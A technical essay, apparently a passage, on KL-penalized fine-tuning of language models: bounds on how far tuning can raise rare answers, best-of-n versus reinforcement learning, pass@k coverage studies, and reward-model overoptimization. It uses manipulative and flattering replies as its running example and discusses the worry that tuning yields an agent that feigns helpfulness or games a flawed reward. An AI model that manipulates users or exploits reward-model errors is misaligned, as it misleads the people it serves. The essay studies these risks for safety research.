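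In his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), Korbak argues that the prior can act as a safety constraint. Nobody can be sure of having the right reward function, and a capable optimizer may find unexpected ways to maximize a wrong one. Human-written text carries a lot of information about what people want, so staying close to it could keep a system from acting in ways that would be unthinkable for humans. The three-answer example supports this argument when β is 0.5 but not when it is 0.1. The argument also depends on the prior being a human one. Korbak describes the stages of training as layers, with each stage's posterior becoming the next stage's prior. If an earlier stage has already made flattery or manipulation more probable, the next stage's KL penalty for it is smaller.

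### What training reaches

The policy π* is the best of all possible policies, whereas training produces one network from a finite number of samples. A training run that draws 100,000 replies from the base model in the example has about a 10% chance of ever drawing the manipulative one. Suppose the run never draws it, learns nothing about manipulation from flattery, and otherwise finds the best policy for β = 0.1. The resulting assistant flatters about 98% of the time. It is 1.1 nats from the base model and scores 1.38 on the penalized objective, whereas π* is 12.4 nats away and scores 1.63. A prediction based on π* would be badly wrong about this assistant, although it would be right about what a longer or luckier run could find.

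The network may also be unable to represent π*. Dymetman shows that maximizing the objective over the available policies then means finding the one with the smallest divergence from π*, D(π‖π*). That policy can look quite unlike π*. His example has five possible answers and compares two policies. The first passes 93% of the time and nearly keeps the base model's proportions among passing answers. The second passes 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. When β is below about 0.06, the second policy scores higher on the objective. So if a network cannot match π* closely, lowering β can push it toward a few passing answers.

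*ARMOR* (2026) describes the same tendency in the training of language models. The KL penalty penalizes a policy for producing answers that the base model finds unlikely, but penalizes it little for dropping answers that the base model would have given. A policy can therefore collapse onto a few "shortcut" answers with little penalty if the base model already gave them. Raising β to 1.0 as a stress test did not solve this, because the penalty then discouraged every change about equally. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward collapse to the expected reward itself; the penalty only opposes that pressure, so developers have to tune β carefully.

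Collapse isn't inevitable. Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained a policy on 100 possible actions, with two separate regions that earned equal reward. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that compares several outputs for the same prompt. With any positive penalty they tried, the policy covered both regions, as the formula predicts. In larger models, they note, developers don't always use an explicit penalty and rarely train to convergence. The policy tends to stay near its starting point anyway, and they consider the penalized optimum a reasonable model of it for that reason. That seems fair for how far a policy moves, but less so for which rare answers it has learned to give. (Stopping early and paying a penalty can have similar effects on answer quality.)

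A system can also approach π* without any further training of the language model. In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) did this with agents built on models whose parameters they could not change. They ran several attempts at a task in parallel, used a small trained network to estimate how much reward each would earn, and repeatedly dropped weak attempts and copied strong ones. Sampling from π* exactly is intractable, but the method gets closer as the number of attempts grows, and with enough attempts it outperformed GRPO. A language model with frozen parameters can thus be part of a strongly optimized system, although the method can only copy behavior that has turned up in at least one attempt.

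### Tuning as conditioning a predictor

If π* is the base model updated on evidence, a tuned assistant may still be a predictor of text, and tuning may only determine what kind of text it predicts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback) and describes it as plausible but uncertain. The alternative is that tuning produces an agent that pursues high reward, possibly by deception. A developer could make a predictor safer by choosing carefully what it predicts, but an agent might keep pursuing its goal whatever the developer asked it to predict.

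Korbak and colleagues' mathematical result is part of the case for the hypothesis. If it holds in practice, a KL penalty would be an effective way to keep the tuned model a conditioned version of the original. If the pretrained model is a predictor and the outcome of training depends heavily on where it begins, tuning may also leave the predictor largely in place. Mixing pretraining text into the tuning, or penalizing divergence from the pretrained model, should keep the model capable of general prediction.

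One argument Hubinger and colleagues give against the hypothesis is that a model able to predict people must already have some machinery for representing how people pursue goals. Tuning might use that machinery to choose the model's own answers and discard the rest of the predictor. They also consider the case where training tends to find the simplest model that scores well, whatever its starting point. A prompt supplies the condition from outside, but a tuned model has to store it in its parameters. A complicated condition might take more space to store than an agent with a simple goal that works out for itself which answers earn reward.

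Even a true predictor might predict the wrong thing. Training on helpfulness could produce a model that predicts a very helpful AI, or one that predicts an AI pretending to be helpful, and both would get high reward. Tuned models also often settle into a narrow range of answers, which should not happen at π*. Hubinger and colleagues take this as a hint that tuned models may differ from π* in other, more worrying ways. They add that a narrower range could be good for safety, because pretrained models sometimes produce text that no human would write.

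The formula for π* cannot settle this dispute, because it gives the probabilities of answers but doesn't specify how the network produces them. A predictor and an agent could match π* equally well on every training question and behave differently on a new one. A predictor could also produce manipulative text. If raters approve of such text, conditioning on approval makes it more likely.

How much more likely a high-reward answer becomes depends on the reward and β. Hubinger and colleagues suggest using bounded rewards, which limit the size of the update, or setting the reward to the logarithm of a person's estimated probability that the answer has some desired property. With a logarithmic reward and β = 1, the tilted policy is exactly the base model conditioned on that property.

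For example, let the property be a rater's approval. Suppose that a manipulative answer with a base probability of one in a million is certain to be approved, while every other answer has a 50% chance. Conditioning on approval doubles the manipulative answer's probability, to two in a million. Lowering β to 0.05 has the same effect as conditioning on twenty independent approvals, which raises the probability to about 51%.

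## How far can a KL budget raise the probability of a rare answer?

A large enough reward gap can outweigh any KL penalty per nat, but a fixed KL budget caps how often a tuned model can give a rare kind of answer, however well that answer scores.

### The ceiling

Sort all the possible answers to a question into two kinds, such as manipulative and not manipulative. Let p be the base model's total probability for the rare kind and q the tuned model's. The divergence then splits exactly into three terms:

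$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \left[\,q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\,\right] + q\,D_{\text{rare}} + (1-q)\,D_{\text{other}}$$

The bracket measures the shift of probability between the two kinds. D_rare and D_other measure how much tuning has rearranged the answers within each kind. *Rate or Fate?* splits the divergence between good and bad answers in a similar way. Neither D_rare nor D_other can be negative, so under a budget of K nats

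$$q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} \;\le\; K$$

This is a case of the data-processing inequality, the rule that discarding detail (here, everything about an answer except its kind) cannot increase a divergence.

A budget of 10 nats is a realistic example. According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective started to fall. With K = 10, an answer that the base model gives once in a million times can rise to about 76%, and one that it gives once in a trillion times can rise to about 39%. Making the answer a million times rarer only halves the ceiling, because the bound depends on the logarithm of p. A slightly looser version makes this easier to see:

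$$q \;\le\; \frac{K + \ln 2}{\ln(1/p)}$$

A KL budget can raise the probability of a sufficiently common answer to 100%. OpenAI notes that restricting a model to a subset of its answers produces a KL divergence equal to minus the logarithm of the subset's probability. With a budget of 10 nats, a tuned model can therefore give an answer every time if the base model gave it at least once in 22,026 times, since e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026.

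A policy can reach the ceiling. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which studies reinforcement learning with automatic checks of correctness, proves that the way to raise the total probability of correct answers with the least KL divergence is to multiply the probability of every correct answer by one common factor and shrink that of every incorrect answer by another. This leaves the proportions within each kind unchanged, so D_rare and D_other are zero and the shift between kinds uses the whole budget. The result is the tilted policy described earlier, for a reward with only two levels. If the reward also differs among the ordinary answers, the tilted policy uses part of the budget to move probability among them, and the rare answer ends up below its ceiling.

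KL divergence is an average over possible answers, so some alarming changes increase it very little. Raising an answer's probability from one in a trillion to one in a thousand makes it a billion times more probable but adds only 0.02 nats, because the tuned model still gives the answer so rarely. Developers also usually average the divergence over questions. An average of 0.1 nats allows 10 nats on 1% of the questions if the policy matches the base model on the rest.

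### Exact support and practical support

If the base model's probability p for an answer is zero and the tuned model's probability q is not, the KL divergence is infinite, so no finite budget permits that answer. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, regard this as a reason to prefer KL divergence to total variation distance, the largest difference between two policies' probabilities for any set of answers. A limit of 0.05 on that distance would let a tuned model give a previously impossible answer up to 5% of the time.

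Wu and colleagues explain that the last step of a language model's network (the softmax) never returns a probability of exactly zero. The model's exact support, meaning the set of strings with nonzero probability, therefore includes practically every string, including every manipulative one, unless a sampling rule sets the probabilities of the least likely tokens to zero.

Practical support is the set of answers likely to appear in a feasible number of samples. An answer with probability s appears at least once in n independent samples with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, so an answer much rarer than one in n will probably not appear. The feasible number depends on who is sampling. A tester may draw a few thousand replies, a training run may use a few hundred thousand, and a popular assistant's users may draw millions in a day.

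A behavior that never appears in testing can still become common after tuning. Wu and colleagues calculate that if 8,192 samples contain no instance of a behavior, a tester can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about one in 2,700. A test of that size would miss a manipulative answer with a base probability of one in 10,000 44% of the time, yet tuning could make that answer certain with a KL divergence of 9.2 nats.

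### Best-of-n at the same number of nats

Best-of-n sampling has a much lower ceiling for rare answers. It can return an answer only if at least one of the n samples contains it, and the chance of that is at most n times the answer's base probability. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, derive the exact distribution. If no two answers tie, then

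$$\pi^{(n)}(y \mid x) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n \;\le\; n\,\pi_0(y \mid x)$$

where F(y) is the base model's probability of an answer that scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) its probability of one that scores strictly lower. The inequality follows because F and F⁻ differ by exactly π₀(y | x) and neither is larger than 1. For the highest-scoring answer, the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With n = 60,000, the formula log n − (n − 1)/n again gives about 10 nats. The third column below is for the case where the rare answer scores higher than every other answer.

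| Base probability | Ceiling with a 10-nat budget | Best of 60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 100% | almost 100% |
| One in a million | 76% | 5.8% |
| One in a billion | 52% | 0.006% |
| One in a trillion | 39% | 0.000006% |

The gap is also wide at small budgets. One nat is enough to raise the probability of a one-in-a-million answer to 9.5%, while best-of-6 sampling, which uses at most 0.96 nats, raises it to only six in a million.

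The best-of-n formula used in these comparisons gives an upper limit on the divergence, although earlier papers had treated it as exact. Beirami and colleagues give a counterexample with two equally likely answers, where the divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with n. They show that the formula is nearly right when n² times the probability of the most likely answer is far below 1, so that the n samples are unlikely to include duplicates. For n = 60,000, every answer's probability must be far below one in 3.6 billion. Long, varied replies can plausibly meet this condition, but short factual ones can't. In the earlier business-plan example, which had just three possible replies, the best of 60,000 is only 1.7 nats from the base model.

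*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the limit to more realistic rewards. The proof represents each score by a draw from an exponential distribution, so best-of-n means taking the largest of n draws and mapping it back to an answer. The KL divergence of the largest draw from a single draw is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n, and, again by the data-processing inequality, mapping back to answers cannot increase it.

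When the samples are varied enough to use the full 10 nats, best-of-n uses most of them to raise the probability of less exceptional answers. The best of 60,000 replies comes roughly from the top sixty-thousandth of the base model's output, ranked by score. A top-scoring answer with a one-in-a-million probability makes up about 6% of that slice. The size of its lead over the next answer makes no difference, because best-of-n uses only the ranking. The tilted policy depends on the size of the lead, so it can use most of its KL budget to raise the probability of one outstanding answer.

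Which answers a system reaches depends at least as much on the procedure that searches for high scores as on the number of nats. Gao and colleagues make a similar point about behavior in general, that some changes to a policy increase KL divergence without affecting the reward, while a very small, well-aimed change could alter behavior substantially within a small KL budget.

### Reaching a rare answer in steps

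Reinforcement learning is not bound by the factor-of-n limit, but it can't reinforce a rare answer until that answer has been sampled and scored. A run that draws a million answers from the base model has about a one-in-a-million chance of seeing a one-in-a-trillion answer. The 39% ceiling is therefore irrelevant unless something else first makes the answer more common.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested this by rewarding models for producing one particular film quotation. Under a reward that gave no credit for near misses, success depended on how often the model produced the quotation before training:

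| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Qwen3-8B, the largest of the four models, never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples, before or after reinforcement learning. When the researchers first taught it the quotation by imitation, the quotation appeared in 43% of samples, and the same reinforcement learning then raised that to 100%.

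Success rates were higher when the reward gave partial credit. Clay and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B a reward based on how few edits would turn its output into the quotation, and its success rate rose to nearly 50%. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single competition mathematics problem, which it initially solved in 3.9% of attempts. A pass-or-fail reward raised this to 10%. A reward that also gave credit for five intermediate results, as judged by another language model, raised it to 92%.

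The paper takes these results as evidence that reinforcement learning can teach behaviors to which the base model gives almost no probability. The mathematics result is weak evidence for this, because a solution that appears once in 25 attempts is already easy to sample. In a harder test, the researchers started with a copy of the model that they had trained away from the correct answer. Partial credit raised this copy's average reward to about 0.6, but it still gave no correct answer in 128 attempts. Partial credit can evidently bring a policy much closer to a rare answer without leading it to produce that answer.

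In theory, checking each token can still greatly reduce the number of scored samples needed. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyzes a simplified linear model with one correct answer to each question. If only the complete answer earns a reward, the number of samples grows in proportion to 1/α, where α is the base model's probability of the correct answer. A base model that does no better than guessing has α = k⁻ᴺ for an answer of N tokens with k options for each, so the number grows exponentially with N. If a checker can confirm each token as the model generates it, the number grows only linearly with N. Ignoring the other factors in the paper's bounds, an answer of 12 tokens with 10 options each would take on the order of a trillion samples without the checker and about 120 with it.

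*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) reaches a compatible result for learners that can use the base model only by sampling from it. Such learners can explore efficiently only if the base model gives near-optimal answers a reasonable probability. Under additional assumptions, exploring over several turns relaxes this requirement so that it applies to individual tokens instead of whole answers.

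In preference tuning, the steps might be degrees of flattery. Suppose one in 100 of the base model's replies is mildly flattering. Suppose also that once the model usually flatters mildly, one reply in 100 is strongly flattering, and that once it usually flatters strongly, one in 100 is manipulative. If one in a million of the base model's replies is manipulative, a direct search needs about a million samples to find one. The staged route needs a few hundred samples to find an example of each step, plus the training needed to make each step common.

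This route works only if training on one step makes the next more probable and each step scores higher than the one before. A reward model makes the second condition easier to meet than a pass-or-fail check, because it gives every reply a graded score. But if raters dislike obvious flattery, the middle step scores worse than the first and training makes it less probable.

Raising a rare answer's probability in steps takes fewer samples but does not reduce the KL divergence required. The divergence compares the final policy with the base model and does not depend on the route between them, so making a one-in-a-million answer certain requires 13.8 nats either way. Best-of-n cannot work in steps because it draws all its samples from the base model. Gao and colleagues describe it as searching very locally around the initial policy. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy that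 the previous step produced, and in their runs without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

### Tokens, whole answers and conversations

Many training systems report or penalize divergence per token. The bound on rare answers, however, concerns the divergence of the whole answer, which is the sum of the divergences at each position, averaged over answers from the tuned model:

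$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here y₍<t₎ is the part of the answer before position t. Even a divergence as small as 0.02 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 500-token reply.

The same average KL divergence per token can describe very different changes. One model might shift its word choice slightly throughout the reply. Another might always open in the voice of a pushy salesman, which the base model does once in 20,000 times. That opening adds log 20,000, or 9.9 nats, to the total divergence. If the base model would naturally go on to pressure the customer after such an opening, the rest of the reply adds almost nothing. Both models average about 0.02 nats per token, and a longer reply would make the second model's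 average even smaller. Cohen and colleagues observed this kind of early divergence in an experiment with a simulated teacher, and they advise developers to consider total divergence instead of divergence per token.

Developers have to estimate the total divergence from samples because they can't sum over every possible answer. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) proposes a less noisy method than averaging log ratios over whole answers. At each position in a sampled answer, the method calculates the divergence exactly from the probabilities of every possible next token, rather than from the sampled token alone. It can therefore detect a rise in the probability of a rare opening word even when no sample contains that word. It still can't detect changes that come after a sequence of words with which no sample begins.

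KL divergence also adds up across replies, so a limit of 1 nat per reply allows 10 nats over a conversation of ten replies. A bound on the chance that an assistant manipulates a user at some point in a conversation must therefore use the base model's probability of manipulation and the KL budget for the whole conversation.

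## Does tuning produce answers the pretrained model would almost never give?

Reinforcement learning can make a rare answer common if the model produces it often enough during training, or if the reward gives credit for partial progress. Researchers have mostly measured how often this happens on mathematics, programming and logic problems, where a program can check each answer. Training on these checks, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), uses no human judgments or reward model, so most of the evidence is about correct answers and applies to preference tuning only by analogy.

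### What pass@k measures

The standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a question is correct. This is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ if each answer is correct with probability s. Researchers don't know s, so they draw n answers, count the c correct ones and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The ratio is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n are all wrong. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,024 answers per question and averages the result over questions.

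Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k at large k measures how many questions a model can solve in at least one of many attempts. RLVR usually raises pass@1, but the starting model often catches up as k grows and sometimes overtakes the tuned one. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives the usual interpretation that, if the starting model catches up, training has mainly moved probability among solutions it could already produce, which researchers call sharpening. If the tuned model solves problems that the starting model fails at the same large k, training has expanded the range of problems the model can solve.

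With pass-or-fail rewards, the best policy under a KL penalty raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. Wu and colleagues show that its pass@k therefore can't be lower than the starting model's at any k. So if a tuned model falls behind the starting model at large k, tuning must have made some correct answers less likely.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) explains the loss by assuming that training adjusts a set of solution strategies shared across questions. Suppose a model tries algebra 80% of the time and draws a diagram 20%. Algebra solves nine questions in ten, and drawing a diagram solves only the other one. The model's pass@1 is 74% and its pass@50 is almost 100%. If training raises the share of algebra to 99.9% on every question, pass@1 rises to 90%, but pass@50 falls to 90.5%. This mix is optimal at β ≈ 0.145 if the model must use the same mix for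 every question.

Small samples can add to the loss of coverage. GRPO compares answers in small groups, and if a model solves a question once in 100 attempts, only about 8% of groups of eight will contain a correct answer. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) cites research that traces lost coverage to such hard questions.

### Gains and losses in The Invisible Leash

Average pass@k can hide gains and losses that cancel out, so Wu and colleagues compare models question by question in *The Invisible Leash?*. They count a question as preserved if both models solve it at least once within the sampling budget, gained if only the tuned model does, and lost if only the starting model does. The current revision gives these counts, among others:

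| Tuned model | Preserved | Gained | Lost | Neither solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

The models answered each mathematics question 4,096 or 8,192 times and each non-mathematics question 1,024 or 2,048 times, except in the OLMo comparison, which used 256 answers.

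Every starting model in this table had already been trained further after pretraining. The ones for ProRL, Skywork and AceReason had been trained on reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, and the one for OLMo had gone through DPO. The table therefore shows what RLVR adds after that training.

Losses exceed gains in every row. Chance alone would produce some of both, because a question that a model solves on average once in 8,192 attempts has only a 63% chance of being solved in any given set of 8,192. But two identical models would show about as many losses as gains, and 175 losses against 48 gains is too uneven for that. The Phi-4 result, 23 losses against 16 gains, could easily be chance.

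Lucky guesses may account for some of the losses. Answers in the American competition AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 8,192 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one. A model with more varied wrong answers is right by chance more often, and RLVR made final answers less varied in every comparison Wu and colleagues report. They acknowledge that checking only the final answer can distort the counts when a model gets many attempts. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) found that some rare correct answers to physics problems were right by coincidence.

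Wu and colleagues also tested ProRL on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved in one attempt and in many.

| Puzzle | Starting model, one attempt | ProRL, one attempt | Starting model, many | ProRL, many | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0.0 | 18.0 | 100 | 100 | 8,192 |
| Graph coloring, 20 vertices | 0.0 | 88.1 | 90.1 | 100 | 4,096 |
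| Boxnet | 2.4 | 9.7 | 34.5 | 49.2 | 16,384 |
| Leg counting | 4.0 | 28.0 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 1,024 |

The starting model almost never solves a graph-coloring puzzle in one attempt, while the ProRL-trained model usually does. With thousands of attempts per puzzle, the starting model solves most of them too. Whether this counts as a new ability depends on the number of attempts, and the single-attempt result is closer to what a user of a chat assistant would notice.

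The lead on boxnet persists at 16,384 attempts, but it may partly reflect formatting. Boxnet requires answers in a strict data format, and ProRL had trained on Reasoning Gym puzzles. Wu and colleagues cleaned up badly formatted answers before scoring them, but they still list better formatting as one possible source of the gains. Training may also have made the model better at combining steps it could already perform separately.

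For school mathematics too, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) attributes most of the gain from short training to formatting, and a modest further gain from sustained training to better reasoning. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 29 problems that it had got wrong before training when it always chose the most probable next token. The untuned model also solved all 29 when it was sampled 64 times per problem.

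### Training length and the choice of objective

Longer training doesn't necessarily widen coverage. Wu and colleagues followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and tested it on a set of olympiad problems. By step 30, the model solved 13 problems it hadn't solved before training and failed 22 that it had. By step 300, those numbers were 5 and 61, and its pass@256 had fallen from 88.0% to 79.7%.

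Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports a much smaller case: Qwen3-14B before and after 200 steps of RLVR, on 30 mathematics problems. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. That fall is a single problem, from 20 solved to 19, and so is weak evidence of lost coverage. The ten problems that the starting model never solved also stayed unsolved. Verma canceled a longer run because of this result but does not claim that it holds for other training methods. (Qwen3-14B has a built-in thinking mode, so it was probably not a raw pretrained model.)

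Two of Verma's other measurements are more informative. The tuned model's accuracy on AIME in thinking mode dropped from 45.8% to 22.2%, far more than the variation between repeated runs. Across 2,048 tokens of mathematics text, the 10% of positions where the starting model was least certain accounted for 70% of the total change in log-probability. This concentration is what we would expect within an answer if tuning sharpened the model's existing distribution, mostly settling choices the model was already unsure about.

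The training objective affects how much coverage a model loses. If a model solves a question with probability p, ordinary expected reward gives the question a weight of 1 in the training update, whatever p is. GRPO gives it a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)), and maximum likelihood, which maximizes the logarithm of p, gives it a weight of 1/p. For a question solved 1% of the time, these weights are 1, about 10 and 100. For one solved 99% of the time, they are 1, about 10 and about 1, so GRPO weights both questions equally.

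*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a method that approaches the 1/p weighting as it draws more samples per question. Under two common methods, GRPO and RLOO, success rates on individual questions moved toward 0 or 1 during training, while under the new method they stayed spread out. The researchers also trained two pretrained Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. On four benchmarks, GRPO's pass@k degraded at large k, where the new method beat both GRPO and the pretrained model in seven of eight comparisons.

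Takashiro and colleagues found a similar effect when they rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for the better of two answers. The model's average pass@1 was slightly lower than with GRPO (39.9% against 40.7%), but its pass@256 was higher (74.3% against 69.3%). These results suggest that the "leash" comes partly from standard objectives and is not a fixed property of reinforcement learning.

Imitation can also widen coverage, because it brings in solutions from outside the model. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset by imitation and, separately, with DAPO. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the starting model's pass@256 was 63.2%. Imitation raised it to 66.9% and DAPO lowered it to 55.2%, although DAPO gave higher accuracy than imitation on a single attempt.

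### Evidence that tuning extends a model's reach

Liu and colleagues, who developed ProRL, argue that models sharpen mainly in fields where they were already well trained, and that prolonged reinforcement learning can substantially extend reasoning elsewhere. The retest by Wu and colleagues partly supports this. Of the 48 questions that ProRL-1.5B-v2 gained, 39 were outside mathematics, but it also lost 113 non-mathematics questions.

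*AuXSpec* (2026) reports a much clearer gain from reinforcement learning, in a 27-billion-parameter model first trained by imitation to write formal specifications of programs. Given 256 attempts at each problem, the final model solved 33 problems that the model before reinforcement learning did not, and failed on only one that the earlier model solved. The final model solved 88.2% of the problems within 8 attempts, more than the earlier model solved within 256. But its lead shrank from 13.0 to 10.6 percentage points between 128 and 256 attempts, and nobody knows how much of it would remain at the 8,192 attempts that Wu and colleagues used.

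Much of the disagreement comes from choices like this. A larger sampling budget lets the starting model find more of its rare solutions. A starting model that is weak at a task has more room to improve, which may be why OLMo gained more questions than any other model in Wu and colleagues' table despite its small budget. Training that deliberately explores tends to preserve more solutions than training only for average success. Extra training steps help only if the model still sometimes samples a correct answer to its hardest questions. For cases where it never does, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* proposes a curriculum and claims that it can take a model beyond its original limits.

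In the physics experiments, reinforcement learning rarely enabled the model to solve the kinds of problem that the starting model never solved in 64 attempts. Neither a different reward nor more training changed this.

Counts of newly solved problems can also mislead when researchers select problems by the tuned model's success. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes eight problems that two models failed in all 16 attempts and a third model solved at least once. The third model's accuracy on them was 9.4% in those 16 attempts but 3.6% with 256 samples.

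### Diversity after preference tuning

Preference tuning has no list of correct answers, so researchers usually measure how varied a model's answers are. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that both reinforcement learning from human feedback and DPO narrow a model's range of outputs. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), PPO training for summarization made answers more alike, both for the same prompt and across different prompts. In some model families, the largest drop in variety comes before preference tuning, when the model learns from demonstrations.

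Narrowing can happen even if training reaches the best policy under a KL penalty. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the base model gives both equally often. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A's reward is higher than B's by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. At β = 1, the best policy gives A 60% of the time, which matches the share of raters who prefer it, but at β = 0.1 it gives A 98% of the time.

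Some of the variety lost in tuning has little value, since a pretrained model's answers include many poor ones. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites a study that counted variety only among high-quality outputs and found more of it in preference-tuned models.

The results also depend on how diversity is measured. ProRL's average token entropy (a measure of spread) rose from 0.44 to 0.52, while the entropy of its final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. Nicolicioiu and colleagues found in their experiments that token entropy captured neither functional diversity (how often extra samples solve new problems) nor semantic diversity (how many different strategies appear).

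A narrower range of answers can still include new ones. The same review of diversity research cites evidence that DPO can shift probability to unintended outputs. Later training can also change what an assistant is likely to say. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) found that rewarding mathematics changed which successful answers a model was likely to sample on instruction-following tasks, and that rewarding instruction following did the same for mathematics. Constraints that kept the model near a reference policy either prevented only part of this change or hurt performance on the task being trained.

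Diversity scores do not show whether a formerly rare answer has become common. The RLVR results are the closest evidence on that question, but they apply only partly to preference tuning. A model fails a hard mathematics problem because it seldom finds a correct solution. A pretrained model was trained on many examples of flattery and manipulation and can probably write both, but most questions don't call for them. A reward model's graded scores can also reward each small step toward extreme behavior. The small number of newly solved problems is therefore weak evidence that preference tuning would leave manipulation rare. It is better evidence that preference tuning would not produce manipulation that requires invention, such as a strategy unlike anything in the training text, because a short run would probably never sample it.

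## What happens to answer quality as optimization against a reward model grows?

A reward model misjudges some answers, whereas a program that checks mathematics answers is rarely wrong. A policy that searches harder for high scores from a reward model will find more of its mistakes, so answer quality tends to rise at first and then fall. This effect, called overoptimization, is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues were the first to measure it carefully in language models, and later work mostly extends or tests their curves.

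### A judge that can score every answer

Gao and colleagues used their 6-billion-parameter gold model in place of InstructGPT's labelers and trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They held back 10% of the 100,000 comparisons for testing. The labels always favored the answer with the higher gold-model score, so they contained no random noise.

The policy in most experiments was a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model already trained on demonstrations. The researchers optimized it against each proxy with either PPO or best-of-n, for n up to 60,000. They shifted the scores so that the policy's average was zero before this optimization, and scaled the gold scores to have a standard deviation of one.

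The paper gives an example from best-of-n sampling with a 12-million-parameter proxy reward model, where the question is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| n | Answer selected | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
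| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score never falls as n grows, because a larger sample can only raise the maximum. The gold score goes up and down. (The gold model also prefers the pothole to the sponge, which is the usual answer to the riddle.)

### Two curves and where they peak

Averaged over many questions, the gold score follows a smooth curve. Gao and colleagues write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and fit one formula to each method:

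$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

Here a and b are positive constants that depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. The best-of-n formula was chosen from data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats) and then confirmed at n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula was the best of several tried. It can't be right very close to the starting point, because its slope there is infinite.

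Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so

$$d^* = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad R^* = \frac{a^2}{4b}$$

For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b log d − b, which gives

$$d^* = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad R^* = b\,e^{a/b - 1}$$

After peaking, answer quality under best-of-n falls back to the untuned policy's level when d reaches twice its value at the peak, which is four times the KL divergence. Under reinforcement learning, quality falls back to that level when d reaches e times its value at the peak, or about 7.4 times the divergence.

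The table shows an invented example with a = 1 for best-of-n, a = 0.6 for reinforcement learning, and b = 0.2 for both.

| KL (nats) | Samples needed for best-of-n | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
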